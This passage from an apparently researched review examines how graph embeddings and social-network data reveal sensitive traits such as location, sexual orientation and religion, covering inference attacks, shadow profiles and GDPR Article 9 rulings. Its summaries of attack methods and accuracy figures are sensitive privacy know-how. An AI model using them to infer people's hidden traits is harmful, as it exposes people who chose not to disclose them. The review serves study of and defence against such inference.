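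Monophily is milder in real networks. At Amherst College, Altenburger and Ugander measured an overdispersion φ of 0.04, which in this kind of network gives an eigenvalue of √0.04, or 0.2. With 75 friends per person, 0.2² × 75 is 3, which is above the detection limit of 1. Homophily at Amherst would fall below the limit, since even an h of 0.55 gives only 0.75. Kojaku and colleagues did not study networks with monophily, but if their limit applies to them, an embedding of such a network could encode gender even though homophily alone would be too weak.

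A very small group leaves a weaker but often detectable trace. Suppose a religious minority makes up 3% of a network and 30% of its members' friends belong to it. Within a five-step window, about 10% of the people reached by a walk from a member are also members, 3.5 times the share expected by chance. The eigenvalue is 0.28, so if the same limit applies to groups of unequal size, 13 friends per person would be enough to detect the group.

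Kojaku and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people with small communities of between 50 and about 316 members. Their standard clustering program, which favours clusters of similar size, often failed to recover these communities from node2vec's vectors. The results improved significantly when they assigned people to the nearest true community centre, so the vectors had separated the groups. An attacker who knows some members of a minority has a similar advantage, because they can train a probe on those members.

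Using too few dimensions can hide a trait, because an embedding with 16 dimensions keeps only about the 16 strongest directions. The window also shrinks weak directions proportionally more than strong ones. A window of five reduces the minority's eigenvalue from 0.28 to 0.08, but reduces an eigenvalue of 0.6 only to 0.28. Directions for towns, schools and workplaces could therefore displace the minority's direction. This protection is unreliable, because a religion concentrated in a few towns would remain partly readable from the directions for those towns. Kojaku and colleagues also found that node2vec still performed well on networks with 50 communities after they cut the vectors from 64 dimensions to 16.

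### Over-smoothing

Stacking many layers in a graph neural network can make everyone's vectors nearly identical, which is called over-smoothing. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains this through two competing effects. Each layer multiplies the distance between the group means by 2h − 1, while the noise falls only as long as the layer brings in people whom earlier layers had not reached. The noise's standard deviation cannot fall below its original value divided by the square root of the network's size.

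In the video-game example, a second layer could raise accuracy from 72% to about 90% if no one's friends had other friends in common. But after ten layers, the expected value shrinks from 0.2 to 0.0012. In a network of 1,000 people, the noise cannot fall below 0.032, so accuracy is then at most about 52%. *Not too little, not too much* (2022) proves a similar pattern for simplified networks. A few rounds of averaging pull members of a community together faster than they pull the communities together, and further rounds then erase the difference between communities. Wu and colleagues note that many widely used networks have no more than four layers, where averaging may still be helping to reveal the group.

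Experiments show the collapse, but researchers disagree about its cause. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, trained Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network to predict the topics of scientific papers in the Cora citation network. Its accuracy was 77.1% with two layers, 36.0% with eight and 31.9% with 16 or more. A variant called GCNII, which mixes the starting features back in at every layer, still reached 76.3% with 64 layers.

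Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, argue that averaging over neighbours causes little of the reported collapse. When they removed the averaging step and kept the weight matrices and nonlinear functions, the vectors still shrank towards zero at a similar rate. Averaging alone smoothed the vectors much more slowly. Standard remedies from other neural networks let them train graph networks with up to 1,024 layers.

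Which account is right matters little for privacy. A company would not deploy a network whose vectors had become useless, and a remedy that preserves the differences the network needs for its task would probably also preserve those between sensitive groups. However, these experiments tested predictions of papers' topics, not whether a probe could recover a personal trait.

Smoothing also tends to remove individual detail before it removes differences between large groups. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a low-pass filter, in which differences that change slowly across the network last longest. If each layer in the toy network replaces everyone's value with their friends' average, the contrast between the Spanish speakers and the others keeps 80% of its size at each layer. A contrast between Ana and Ben, who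 are friends with each other and share all their other friends, halves and changes sign at each layer. A sensitive attribute that divides the network into two large communities can therefore be one of the last differences to disappear.

### Why deleting the attribute column changes little

An organisation might try to protect an attribute by deleting its column from the profile data before training. This has no effect on DeepWalk or node2vec, which use only the links. In a graph neural network, deletion removes the direct record of the attribute but leaves the links and any features that correlate with it. The network in the video-game example never received anyone's group either.

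In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained models on two credit datasets, first with all columns and then without the four most closely correlated with the sensitive attribute. They measured the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. The table shows this gap in percentage points for a graph convolutional network and for a model that ignored the links.

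| Dataset and attribute | Model | All columns | Four columns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, gender | With links | 35.2 | 11.4 |
| German, gender | Without links | 29.3 | 8.3 |
| Credit, age | With links | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| Credit, age | Without links | 11.9 | 11.5 |

Deleting four columns greatly reduced the gap on the German data but did not eliminate it. Averaging had made some features that were almost unrelated to gender closely correlated with it. Choosing the four columns by their correlation with gender after averaging reduced the gap further, from 11.4 to 8.3 points.

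On the Credit data, deleting age hardly changed the gap in predictions between the two age groups, with or without links, so the links cannot be the main reason the gap remained. The remaining columns may still have contained information about age, or the groups may have differed in how often they repaid their debts. A gap in predictions is only indirect evidence of what the vectors encode. The links in this dataset also represent similar spending and repayment behaviour rather than friendship, according to Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*.

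*MAPPING* (2024) examines inference more directly, with attackers who know the attribute for a few people and try to infer it for the rest. Biased features helped these attackers more than biased links did. Reducing the bias in both lowered the attacks' accuracy by only about 10%.

How much the links reveal about a sensitive attribute depends on the attribute and the kind of network. Deleting the attribute's column is enough only if the attribute is unrelated to both the remaining columns and the pattern of links. An organisation cannot establish this by checking the columns one at a time, because a feature that correlates weakly with the attribute in the raw data may correlate strongly with it after one or two layers of averaging across neighbours.

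## How well attributes can be inferred from embeddings

An embedding can encode an attribute and still reveal little to an attacker about any one person. How much the attacker learns depends on what data they already have, how strongly social ties correlate with the attribute, and how common the attribute is. Tests on embeddings of real social ties mainly cover gender and location, so the evidence on other attributes comes from related data, such as the Facebook pages people like.

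### What an attacker needs

To infer hidden attributes with a probe, an attacker needs the targets' vectors, a way to match those vectors to accounts, and comparable vectors for people whose attributes the attacker knows.

The vectors could come from an employee, a contractor, a data breach or a public release. Duddu and colleagues note that organisations often release embeddings for further processing because they take less storage than the network. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, add that a service may expose them for retrieval, recommendation or debugging. Known attributes are often easier to get, because many users publicly state what others hide.

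An attacker who trains a probe on DeepWalk or node2vec embeddings needs people with known attributes from the same training run as the targets, or a way to align the two runs' vectors. Training depends only on dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. Two runs on the same network can therefore produce equally good embeddings in which the direction that separates two groups is different, so a probe trained on one run could be useless on the other. Comparable vectors are easier to get with a graph neural network, because anyone who can run the trained model can apply it to another network.

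In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the embedding vectors or the model's internal weights, while in a black-box attack they can only submit data and read the model's predictions. An attacker with no access to the model may instead rely on data from another network.

### Location and gender from node embeddings

Duddu and colleagues tested the white-box case by giving the attacker the vectors and true attributes of 30% of the users and measuring how well a probe predicted the attribute for other users. As probes, they tried a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes). The table shows the F1 scores for predicting location on the music site LastFM (18 categories) and gender on Facebook (three categories).

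| Embedding | Classifier | Location, LastFM | Gender, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | Neural network | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| DeepWalk | Random forest | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| DeepWalk | Support vector machine | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| node2vec | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| node2vec | Random forest | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| node2vec | Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.61 |

Location was easier to infer even though the LastFM users had only about seven links each, compared with 44 on Facebook. The tendency of users to link to others who share the attribute seems to matter more here than the number of links.

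Besides leaving out the majority baseline, Duddu and colleagues don't give the share of users in each class or say how they averaged F1 over the classes. The node2vec vectors still revealed a good deal about where people lived. If the researchers averaged the classes equally (macro-F1), always guessing the same location could score at most 1/18, or 0.06. If they pooled all predictions (micro-F1), a majority guess could match 0.83 only if 83% of the users shared one location. That guess would then have easily beaten every DeepWalk probe, and classifiers rarely do that much worse than a constant guess. The baseline is therefore probably no higher than about 0.6.

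The gender result remains ambiguous. A score of 0.61 would be a serious leak if it is a macro-F1, because always guessing the same one of three categories scores at most 0.33, but if it is a micro-F1, it might be no better than always guessing the most common gender. All six scores lie within 0.04 of one another, and they hardly improved when the attacker knew the gender of 50% of the users instead of 30%. This could mean that the probes mostly guess the largest class, or that the embeddings contain a weak signal that can be learned from a small sample. For location, the same increase raised the DeepWalk scores to between 0.69 and 0.71 and the best node2vec score to 0.86.

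The difference of about 0.2 in F1 between the DeepWalk and node2vec embeddings must come from the walk settings or other details of training, since DeepWalk is node2vec with an unsteered walk. A low score on one embedding therefore does not show that another embedding of the same network is safe.

### Ethnicity, politics and other traits from Likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested a wider range of traits, but they used data linking people to Facebook pages rather than to each other. They built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 things that Facebook users could "Like", such as bands, films and brands. Each entry was 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 otherwise.

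They then compressed each row to 100 numbers, or 30 for a few traits with little data, using singular value decomposition, which finds the short vectors that best reproduce the full table. These vectors resemble node embeddings because each person's vector is computed only from links. They fitted a logistic regression to the vectors and tested it on people left out of the fitting.

| Trait | Source of the true value | AUC |
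|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Researchers' judgement of profile pictures | 0.95 |
| Gender | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 |
| Lesbian or straight, women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.75 |
| Use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | Online survey | 0.65–0.73 |

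Kosinski and colleagues report that their model correctly discriminates between gay and heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, though it is easy to misread as the percentage of men classified correctly.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on popular pages only weakly connected to the trait, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Even one randomly chosen Like gave predictions somewhat better than chance, and each further Like helped less than the one before. Avoiding a few revealing pages would therefore give a user little protection.

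These figures are weak evidence of how well friendships predict attributes, because people like a page for its subject but often make friends with whoever is in their class or office. Likes separated women from men almost perfectly, while Zheleva and Getoor's best attack using college friendships predicted gender correctly for only 68.6% of students. Friendship embeddings might also reveal ethnicity, because friendships follow ethnicity closely, but the results from Likes can't establish that.

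Likes also contain some information about income. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates. The correlation between predicted and true income was at most 0.43, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in income between people.

### Attacks without the vectors

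Suppose a company keeps its vectors private but lets customers query its model. An attacker's correct guess about a user is evidence that the model leaks information only if the attacker could not have made the same guess without it. Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) compared two attacks in *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?* In the first, the attacker doesn't use the model and fills in the missing attributes by repeatedly spreading known values along the links, or between people with similar profiles if the links aren't available. In the second, the attacker also submits these guesses to the model and keeps the ones for which its predictions are most confident, on the theory that a model is more confident about data that match its training data.

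Querying the model generally revealed little more about people's attributes than estimating the missing values without it. This suggests that black-box access adds little privacy risk, but friends' data may still reveal the attributes without any queries. The result does not cover released embedding vectors, which contain more detail than a final prediction.

*Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) goes further and describes an attack that needs no access to an existing model. The attacker has the links and non-sensitive profile data of a target network, plus an auxiliary network in which the sensitive attributes are visible. The attacker trains a graph neural network on the auxiliary network to predict several attributes at once, then adapts it to the target network, partly by treating its most confident predictions there as true.

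Two of the four datasets contain friendships on the Slovak social network Pokec, from two provinces with about 67,000 users each. The sensitive attributes were region, gender and age, each reduced to two classes. The other two, German and Credit, link bank clients and credit card users, respectively, who have similar financial records. The table compares Taipan with separate models for each attribute and with random guesses that follow the frequency of each class. It shows the results with GraphSAGE as the underlying network.

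| Target | Auxiliary data | AUC, separate models | AUC, Taipan | All attributes right, frequency guess | All right, separate models | All right, Taipan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n | Other half of Pokec-n | 0.82 | 0.77 | 22% | 49% | 57% |
| Pokec-z | Other half of Pokec-z | 0.83 | 0.80 | 18% | 49% | 56% |
| Pokec-z | Pokec-n | 0.73 | 0.66 | 19% | 37% | 35% |
| German | Credit | 0.51 | 0.52 | 35% | 39% | 33% |

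With auxiliary data from the same province, the Taipan attack got all three attributes right for more than half of the users. Always guessing the larger class for each attribute is a stronger baseline than random guessing, but given the class sizes, it would get all three right for only about 19% to 27% of users if the attributes were independent.

It is less clear which attributes Taipan revealed. Song and Palanisamy publish only averages over the three attributes and the gap between the easiest and the hardest. On Pokec-z, Taipan's average AUC was 0.80 and the gap was 0.20, so the hardest attribute must have had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.74. We don't know whether that attribute was gender. We also don't know how much the friendships contributed, because the attacker had more than 260 profile fields and no comparison left out the friendships.

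Performance fell sharply when the auxiliary data came from a different group of users. Training on one province and attacking the other reduced Taipan's AUC from 0.80 to 0.66. In this setting, the separate models had a higher average AUC than Taipan with all three types of graph neural network, although Song and Palanisamy write that Taipan consistently outperformed them. Taipan was consistently ahead only on some other measures, such as F1. Training on credit card users and attacking bank clients gave an AUC of 0.51 to 0.54, hardly better than chance. An attacker therefore needs auxiliary data that closely resembles the target network, although even Pokec users from another province provided some information.

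Song and Palanisamy found that users with many links and similar neighbours were the most exposed. The attack still recovered some attributes from networks published with formal privacy protection. They studied only homophilic networks, so the results don't cover networks where links mostly join unlike people.

Song and Palanisamy used ordinary graph neural networks to predict Pokec users' fields of work from their friendships and profiles, with an AUC between 0.60 and 0.67. This is better than chance but much weaker than the results for predicting ethnicity or politics from Likes.

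### Why rare traits are hard to infer

All of these scores can overstate how certain an attacker can be about one person. Suppose 2% of users have a chronic illness, and a probe detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, the probe flags 160 of the 200 who are ill and 490 of the 9,800 who are not, so only about 25% of the 650 flagged users are ill.

The same probe would be much more reliable for a common trait. If half of the users had the trait, it would correctly flag 4,000 people and wrongly flag 250, so 94% of its flags would be right.

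The illness probe classifies 94.7% of users correctly, compared with 98% if every user were labeled healthy. Its predictions are still informative, because a flagged user is about 12 times as likely to be ill as a random user. An insurer that wanted to avoid sick customers might find that useful, but three quarters of the flagged users it turned away would be healthy.

Low base rates made *Gaydar*'s flags unreliable, and Kosinski and colleagues' model has the same problem. In their data, 4.3% of men counted as gay. If the scores of gay and straight men followed bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.88, a cut-off that identified 80% of gay men would also flag about 21% of straight men, and only about 15% of the flagged men would be gay. A stricter cut-off could make about 59% of the flags correct, but it would miss 80% of gay men.

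An attacker can infer an attribute more accurately by combining sources, so even a vector that reveals little by itself can help expose someone. If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 128 of the 160 ill users again but only about 25 of the 490 healthy ones. About 84% of the users flagged twice would be ill. Two probes trained on the same vectors would not give this benefit, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Combining friendships with Likes, purchases or location records might bring the errors closer to independence.

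### Recovering friendships from vectors

Attackers can also try to recover the network's links. In *DeepWalking Backwards*, Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021) took vectors from a close variant of DeepWalk and searched for a network that would produce nearly the same vectors. They proved that exact recovery is possible in an idealised case with an infinitely long window and as many dimensions as there are people.

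With realistic settings, the search often failed to recover specific links or the number of triangles (groups of three people who are all linked). It usually preserved communities, and some became more distinct. In a simulated network of 1,000 nodes in four groups, the network recovered from 32 numbers per node had the right groups but different links. An embedding may therefore hide who a person's friends are but reveal which community they belong to. For someone in a persecuted minority, revealing their community could be more dangerous than revealing their friends.

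An attacker who already knows part of the network can train a model to recognise links. When Duddu and colleagues tried this on three citation networks, the attack was right for 93%, 91% and 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Links are far rarer than most traits, so the base-rate problem is much worse. Cora, the network on which the attack was 91% accurate, has 2,708 papers and 5,429 links, but nearly 3.7 million possible pairs. If the attack were equally accurate for linked and unlinked pairs, applying it to all of them would find about 4,900 true links and 340,000 false ones, so only 1.4% of the links it claimed would be real. The attack would be more useful against a particular pair of people whom the attacker already had reason to connect. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, notes that the need to search every pair limits such attacks on large networks. VK's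 194 million users, for example, form about 19 quadrillion pairs.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well a simple comparison of vectors ranks linked pairs above unlinked ones in nine networks, none of which consists of friendships. With vectors from a two-layer graph convolutional network, the AUC was 0.76 for political blogs but 0.35 for two sets of university web pages whose links mostly join pages of different types. An AUC below 0.5 means that linked pages tended to have less similar vectors than unlinked ones, so an attacker who knew this could reverse the ranking and reach 0.65.

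### Traces of deleted accounts

When a user leaves a platform, deleting their account and vector does not undo their effect on other users' vectors. Ellers, Cochez and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Attacks on Network Embeddings*, tested whether an attacker could use this effect to identify a deleted user's friends. The attacker, who has the remaining network and the remaining users' old vectors, trains a new embedding on that network and looks for users whose distances to others have changed. To learn which changes indicate a lost friend, the attacker deletes more users from the network and observes how the distances change.

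In a sample of 2,000 Facebook users, the attack on node2vec vectors had an AUC of 0.72. On average, 4.1 of the ten people it ranked as most likely to be the deleted user's friends actually were. A random list of ten would contain about 0.07 friends of a user with 14 friends, the average in this network. The attack worked better on HOPE, an embedding method based on counts of paths between users, with an AUC of 0.91 and six correct names out of ten. HOPE gives nearly the same result on every run, while node2vec's vectors vary by chance, which can hide the traces of a deletion.

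On the Facebook sample, having few friends did not protect users from the attack on HOPE embeddings. HOPE's AUC for these users was 1.00 after rounding, so the attack ranked their friends at or near the top of the list. The ten people it ranked as most likely friends included 1.2 actual friends on average, and most of these users had only about one friend to find. With node2vec, the top ten included none of their friends.

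The experiments on identifying a deleted user's friends covered small networks and one deletion at a time, and the attacker knew the embedding method and its settings. In simulated networks, identifying the friends became harder as the network grew. The attack would probably be much weaker on a large platform where thousands of people leave every day, because the traces of their deletions would overlap. Where the attack works, it can also expose attributes, because someone who recovers half of a deleted user's friends can guess the user's politics or religion from theirs. Even wrongly identified friends may help if they come from the same social circle.

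### The evidence for each attribute

The strongest result from an embedding of social ties is for location. Evidence for ethnicity and politics is strong only when the links are to pages or public figures, and evidence about health is limited to substance use. The table separates links between people from other kinds of link. "No direct test" means that none of these studies ran one, though others may have.

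| Attribute | Links between people | Other links |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Zheleva and Getoor: hardly better than the baseline from college friendships | Kosinski and colleagues: AUC of 0.85 from Likes. Barberá: about 95% of donors matched to their party from follows of political accounts |
| Occupation | Song and Palanisamy: AUC of 0.60–0.67 for field of work, from friendships and profiles together | No direct test. Matz and colleagues: correlation of up to 0.43 with income, from Likes and status updates |
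| Health | No direct test | Kosinski and colleagues: AUC of 0.65–0.73 for substance use, from Likes. No direct test for illness |
| Gender | Duddu and colleagues: F1 of up to 0.61 from embeddings, with no baseline. Zheleva and Getoor: 68.6% correct from friend lists, baseline 50% | Kosinski and colleagues: AUC of 0.93 from Likes |
| Ethnicity | No direct test | Kosinski and colleagues: AUC of 0.95 from Likes |
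| Location | Duddu and colleagues: F1 of up to 0.83 from embeddings, with no baseline. Zheleva and Getoor: 56.5% correct from Flickr contacts, baseline 27.7% | Zheleva and Getoor: 63.5% correct from Flickr groups, baseline 27.7% |

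## Consent and law when friends' data reveal an attribute

The people whose data train a probe have usually stated their attribute voluntarily, while its targets may have chosen not to. Several researchers conclude that individual consent cannot protect an attribute that others can infer. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some members of a network disclose the attribute.
2. Links between members correlate with the attribute.
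3. The platform sees both the disclosures and the links.
4. Therefore, a member's silence does not keep the attribute private.

Suppose a network has two religions of equal size, and 80% of everyone's links stay within their own religion. Nadia hides her religion and has ten friends, eight of whom share it. If none of them state their religion, the platform learns nothing from them. If half do, it will typically see four friends of her religion and one of the other. The simple formula for friend lists then gives odds of 64 to 1 that Nadia shares the religion of the four. That formula overstates the odds, but the platform can still guess her religion much better than before, without Nadia having done anything.

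The premises hold only for some attributes. Few people state an illness on a profile, so a platform may have too few examples to learn from. Links also correlate with some attributes much more strongly than with others. At the college Zheleva and Getoor studied, friendships revealed almost nothing about politics. By contrast, *Social context in political stance detection*, a study of Twitter, reports that even indirect interactions gave strong signals about the views of users who may never have expressed them.

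A platform necessarily sees its members' links, but it can also collect links to people who never joined. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) recount in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* how a bug in 2013 revealed that Facebook had gathered email addresses and phone numbers from its users' contact lists. Facebook officials replied that this did not breach privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily, but the people on those lists had not agreed to this.

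### The Friendster study

A shadow profile is information about someone who did not supply it. Sarigol and colleagues call the profile partial if it fills in what a member withheld, and full if it describes someone without an account. They tested whether Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, could have built such profiles of people's sexual orientation.

Their data came from the Internet Archive and contained 3,431,335 public profiles with 11 million friendships among them. Of these users, 1,027,400 had stated a romantic interest in men, women or both. The researchers sorted them into six groups by gender and stated interest. These labels are crude, since users who had selected both genders counted as bisexual. They made up a quarter of the users, while gay men and lesbians together made up about 6%.

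To test partial profiles, Sarigol and colleagues kept each user's label with probability R and hid it otherwise, with R between 0.1 and 0.9. They described each user by the people up to three links away, including how many belonged to each gender and each orientation, and used only the labels that were still visible. A random forest learned from the visible users and predicted the orientation of the hidden ones. The researchers scored it with Cohen's kappa,

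κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. They then fitted a straight line to κ as R increased and called its slope the privacy leak factor. A factor of 0.24 means that κ would rise by 0.24 if disclosure went from nobody to everybody. For full profiles, the factor measures the rise in κ as the network grows. The table gives the full-profile factors for the case where 90% of members share their contact lists.

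| Group | Share of users | Leak factor, partial profiles | Leak factor, full profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lesbians | 2% | 0.02 | 0.004 |

As other members disclosed more, predictions improved 12 times as fast for gay men as for straight men. This rate of improvement does not measure how predictable a group is to begin with, so it could be near zero for a group that is easy to identify at every level of disclosure.

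Lesbians had a low factor for a different reason. Precision rose to 60%, but recall stayed between 2% and 4%. At the top of both ranges, the classifier would find 40 out of 1,000 lesbians whose orientation was hidden, miss 960 and wrongly flag about 27 other people. Withholding their orientation protected most of these women from this classifier. But for anyone it flagged, the probability of being a lesbian rose from 2% to 60%.

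To test full profiles, Sarigol and colleagues used Friendster's ID numbers, which show the order in which people joined. They treated early users as members and later ones as non-users, and assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members shared their contact lists. The classifier used only a non-user's contacts and the structure of the network around them. Averaged over the groups, the leak factor was 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16 for the three levels of sharing, so non-users became more predictable as the network grew. There was no significant increase for lesbians.

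The predictions were still far from accurate. With 60% of users inside the network and 90% of them sharing contacts, the classifier correctly classified 52% of non-users who had at least one contact inside. Always guessing "straight man" would be correct about 47% of the time if non-users resembled the whole sample. Gay men were easier to identify if they had more gay friends. When about a tenth of a gay non-user's friends in the network were gay men, the classifier identified him only 9% of the time, and the rate rose clearly when the share was between 20% and 50%.

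The hidden labels in the study all came from users who had disclosed their orientation, and the "non-users" all joined later, so the study did not test people who had kept their orientation private. Its results, like those of Jernigan and Mistree's program, may not hold for such people. However, Friendster had more data than the researchers, who estimate that a fuller analysis would have covered some 70 million links. They showed that Friendster could have built shadow profiles of some people, but say they have no evidence that such profiles exist.

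The 2018 review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from online data, and two of those used Friendster.

### Later work on people outside the network

Garcia extended the Friendster analysis to relationship status in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017). He found that the size of the network and the share of members who disclose their contacts multiply each other's effect. This may be because the platform has a record of a friendship only if the friend has joined and shared their contacts. If half of a person's friends have joined and half of those share their contacts, the platform has a record of a quarter of that person's friendships. If both shares rise to 90%, it has a record of 81%.

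A platform may also be able to infer relationships that nobody uploaded. Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, combined friendships between members with members' email contacts outside the network to predict a substantial proportion of the relationships between non-members.

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, tested shadow profiles on a network that was still active. They took 1,017 random Twitter users and asked what Twitter could have inferred about them before they joined. They predicted each user's city as the most common city among friends who had joined earlier and used Twitter's mobile app. They took app use as a sign that those friends had shared their contacts.

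The median error was 69 kilometres, compared with 6,309 kilometres for a guess from randomly chosen users, and the predicted city was correct 32% of the time. An error of 69 kilometres is informative, even though random users from around the world are an easy baseline to beat. In the fitted line, the error fell by about 29% with each doubling of the number of friends who shared their contacts.

Predictions of what users would write in their profile biographies were no better than chance overall, and beat it only for users with more friends than average. Garcia and colleagues also found no evidence that Twitter builds such profiles. The prediction results suggest that silence protects some attributes better than others, and people with few contacts on the platform better than people with many.

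### Whether a guess is a disclosure

One reply to the consent argument is that a probabilistic guess is not a disclosure. If Nadia tells a colleague her religion, the colleague knows it, but a platform that estimates it from what her friends chose to say may be wrong, and nobody has broken a confidence. Counting every such guess as a loss of privacy would also treat ordinary behaviour as a privacy violation. Anyone who knows that most people in a village are Catholic can guess a villager's religion, but her neighbours do not violate her privacy by going to church.

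The reply is convincing when a guess applies equally to everyone, but less so when the guess singles people out by their own links. The Friendster classifier identified some women as 30 times as likely to be lesbians as a random user, and an employer or a police force could act on that without being certain. Women it flagged wrongly could suffer the same treatment, although nobody would have learned a true secret about them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what privacy protects. A weak or mistaken guess does not violate privacy if privacy protects only facts, but accuracy matters less if privacy also protects people from being singled out on the basis of such guesses.

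Consent can still be useful even if a good guess counts as a disclosure. Refusing to state an attribute is not enough to protect it, but a company that wants to know Nadia's religion still has to train a classifier and apply it to her, and a law could require her consent for that step.

Garcia and colleagues call for new legal frameworks because terms of service bind only a user and a company, while the data a user shares also affect other people. Making privacy a collective matter could mean restricting what people say about themselves, but that would be a serious loss of freedom. A gay man who comes out online makes his gay friends slightly easier to identify, yet few people would want him to need his friends' permission. Restricting what the company may infer, rather than what he may say, would leave him free to come out.

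### Article 9 and data that reveal a trait indirectly

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives extra protection to special category data. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the person's explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. A friend's consent or public profile does not satisfy either exception. Gender, age and location are not on the list, so they get only the ordinary protection for personal data, although location is the attribute that researchers have inferred best from embeddings of social ties.

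In case C-184/20, Lithuanian law required an executive to file a declaration of interests, which included his partner's name, for publication online. Practical Privacy's *Special category edition* explains that the Lithuanian court worried that the name could reveal that someone lived with a person of the same sex. In 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the name would count as processing special category data. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person".

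Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out that the Court could have read the word "concerning" more narrowly, so that a partner's name would not concern anyone's sexual orientation. The Court instead relied on the word "reveal". In the passage quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, the Court included data that reveal a trait "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

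Two later rulings weaken the legal defence that a guess is not a disclosure. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that Article 9 applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it held that customers' orders for medicines were health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves.

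The privacy campaigner Max Schrems's case against Meta concerned personalised advertising and data about sexual orientation. The case involved an analysis Schrems had commissioned of his Facebook friend list, which concluded that he was gay. *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (Rantos, 2024) advised the Court on whether Schrems had made his orientation public. The Court ruled in October 2024 that his public mention of his orientation did not allow Meta to process other data about it. It did not decide whether a friend list is itself special category data.

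### Vectors from which nobody has inferred anything

Suppose a platform computes embeddings to suggest friends. Someone could train a probe to predict users' religion from them, but nobody has. The rulings on names and medicines do not settle whether Article 9 covers these embeddings.

The wording of C-184/20 favours treating embeddings as covered. The Court asked whether the partner's name was liable to reveal the executive's orientation and did not require proof that a reader had worked it out. The 2023 ruling makes the company's intentions irrelevant, so a platform could not defend itself by saying it only wanted to suggest friends. It also held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if even one item is sensitive. The same reasoning might apply to a vector, where information about religion may be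 spread over all 128 numbers.

But a vector is much harder to interpret than a name. Anyone can guess gender from most first names, while inferring religion from an embedding takes a trained probe. A broad reading of Article 9 would also cover friend lists, music preferences and home addresses, since they all reveal something about ethnicity or religion. A platform could hardly process any of them without relying on one of the article's exceptions. A court might therefore apply Article 9 only where someone could realistically infer the attribute with reasonable reliability.

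The Court has not said how reliable an inference must be. A test based on accuracy would also give different results for different people, as with the Friendster data, which were revealing for only a few lesbians. To find out whom its vectors expose, a company would have to train a probe on people's known orientations, which would itself involve processing special category data.

Article 9 applies only to personal data, and vectors without names may not always qualify. The platform that computed the vectors can match them to accounts, so for the platform they are personal data. A contractor who receives only the vectors may be unable to match them. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* describes a September 2025 ruling in which the Court held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data under certain circumstances.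 Whether the vectors are personal data may therefore depend on who holds them and what other information the holder has.

### The Digital Omnibus proposals

The European Commission came close to proposing a much narrower rule. In November 2025, noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) set out leaked drafts of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. PYMNTS reported that the draft would have limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a trait of a specific person, excluding information obtainable only by comparison or deduction. Under that wording, embeddings would almost certainly have fallen outside Article 9.

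The Commission dropped this change before publishing the package on 19 November (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). Anu Talus, who chaired the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

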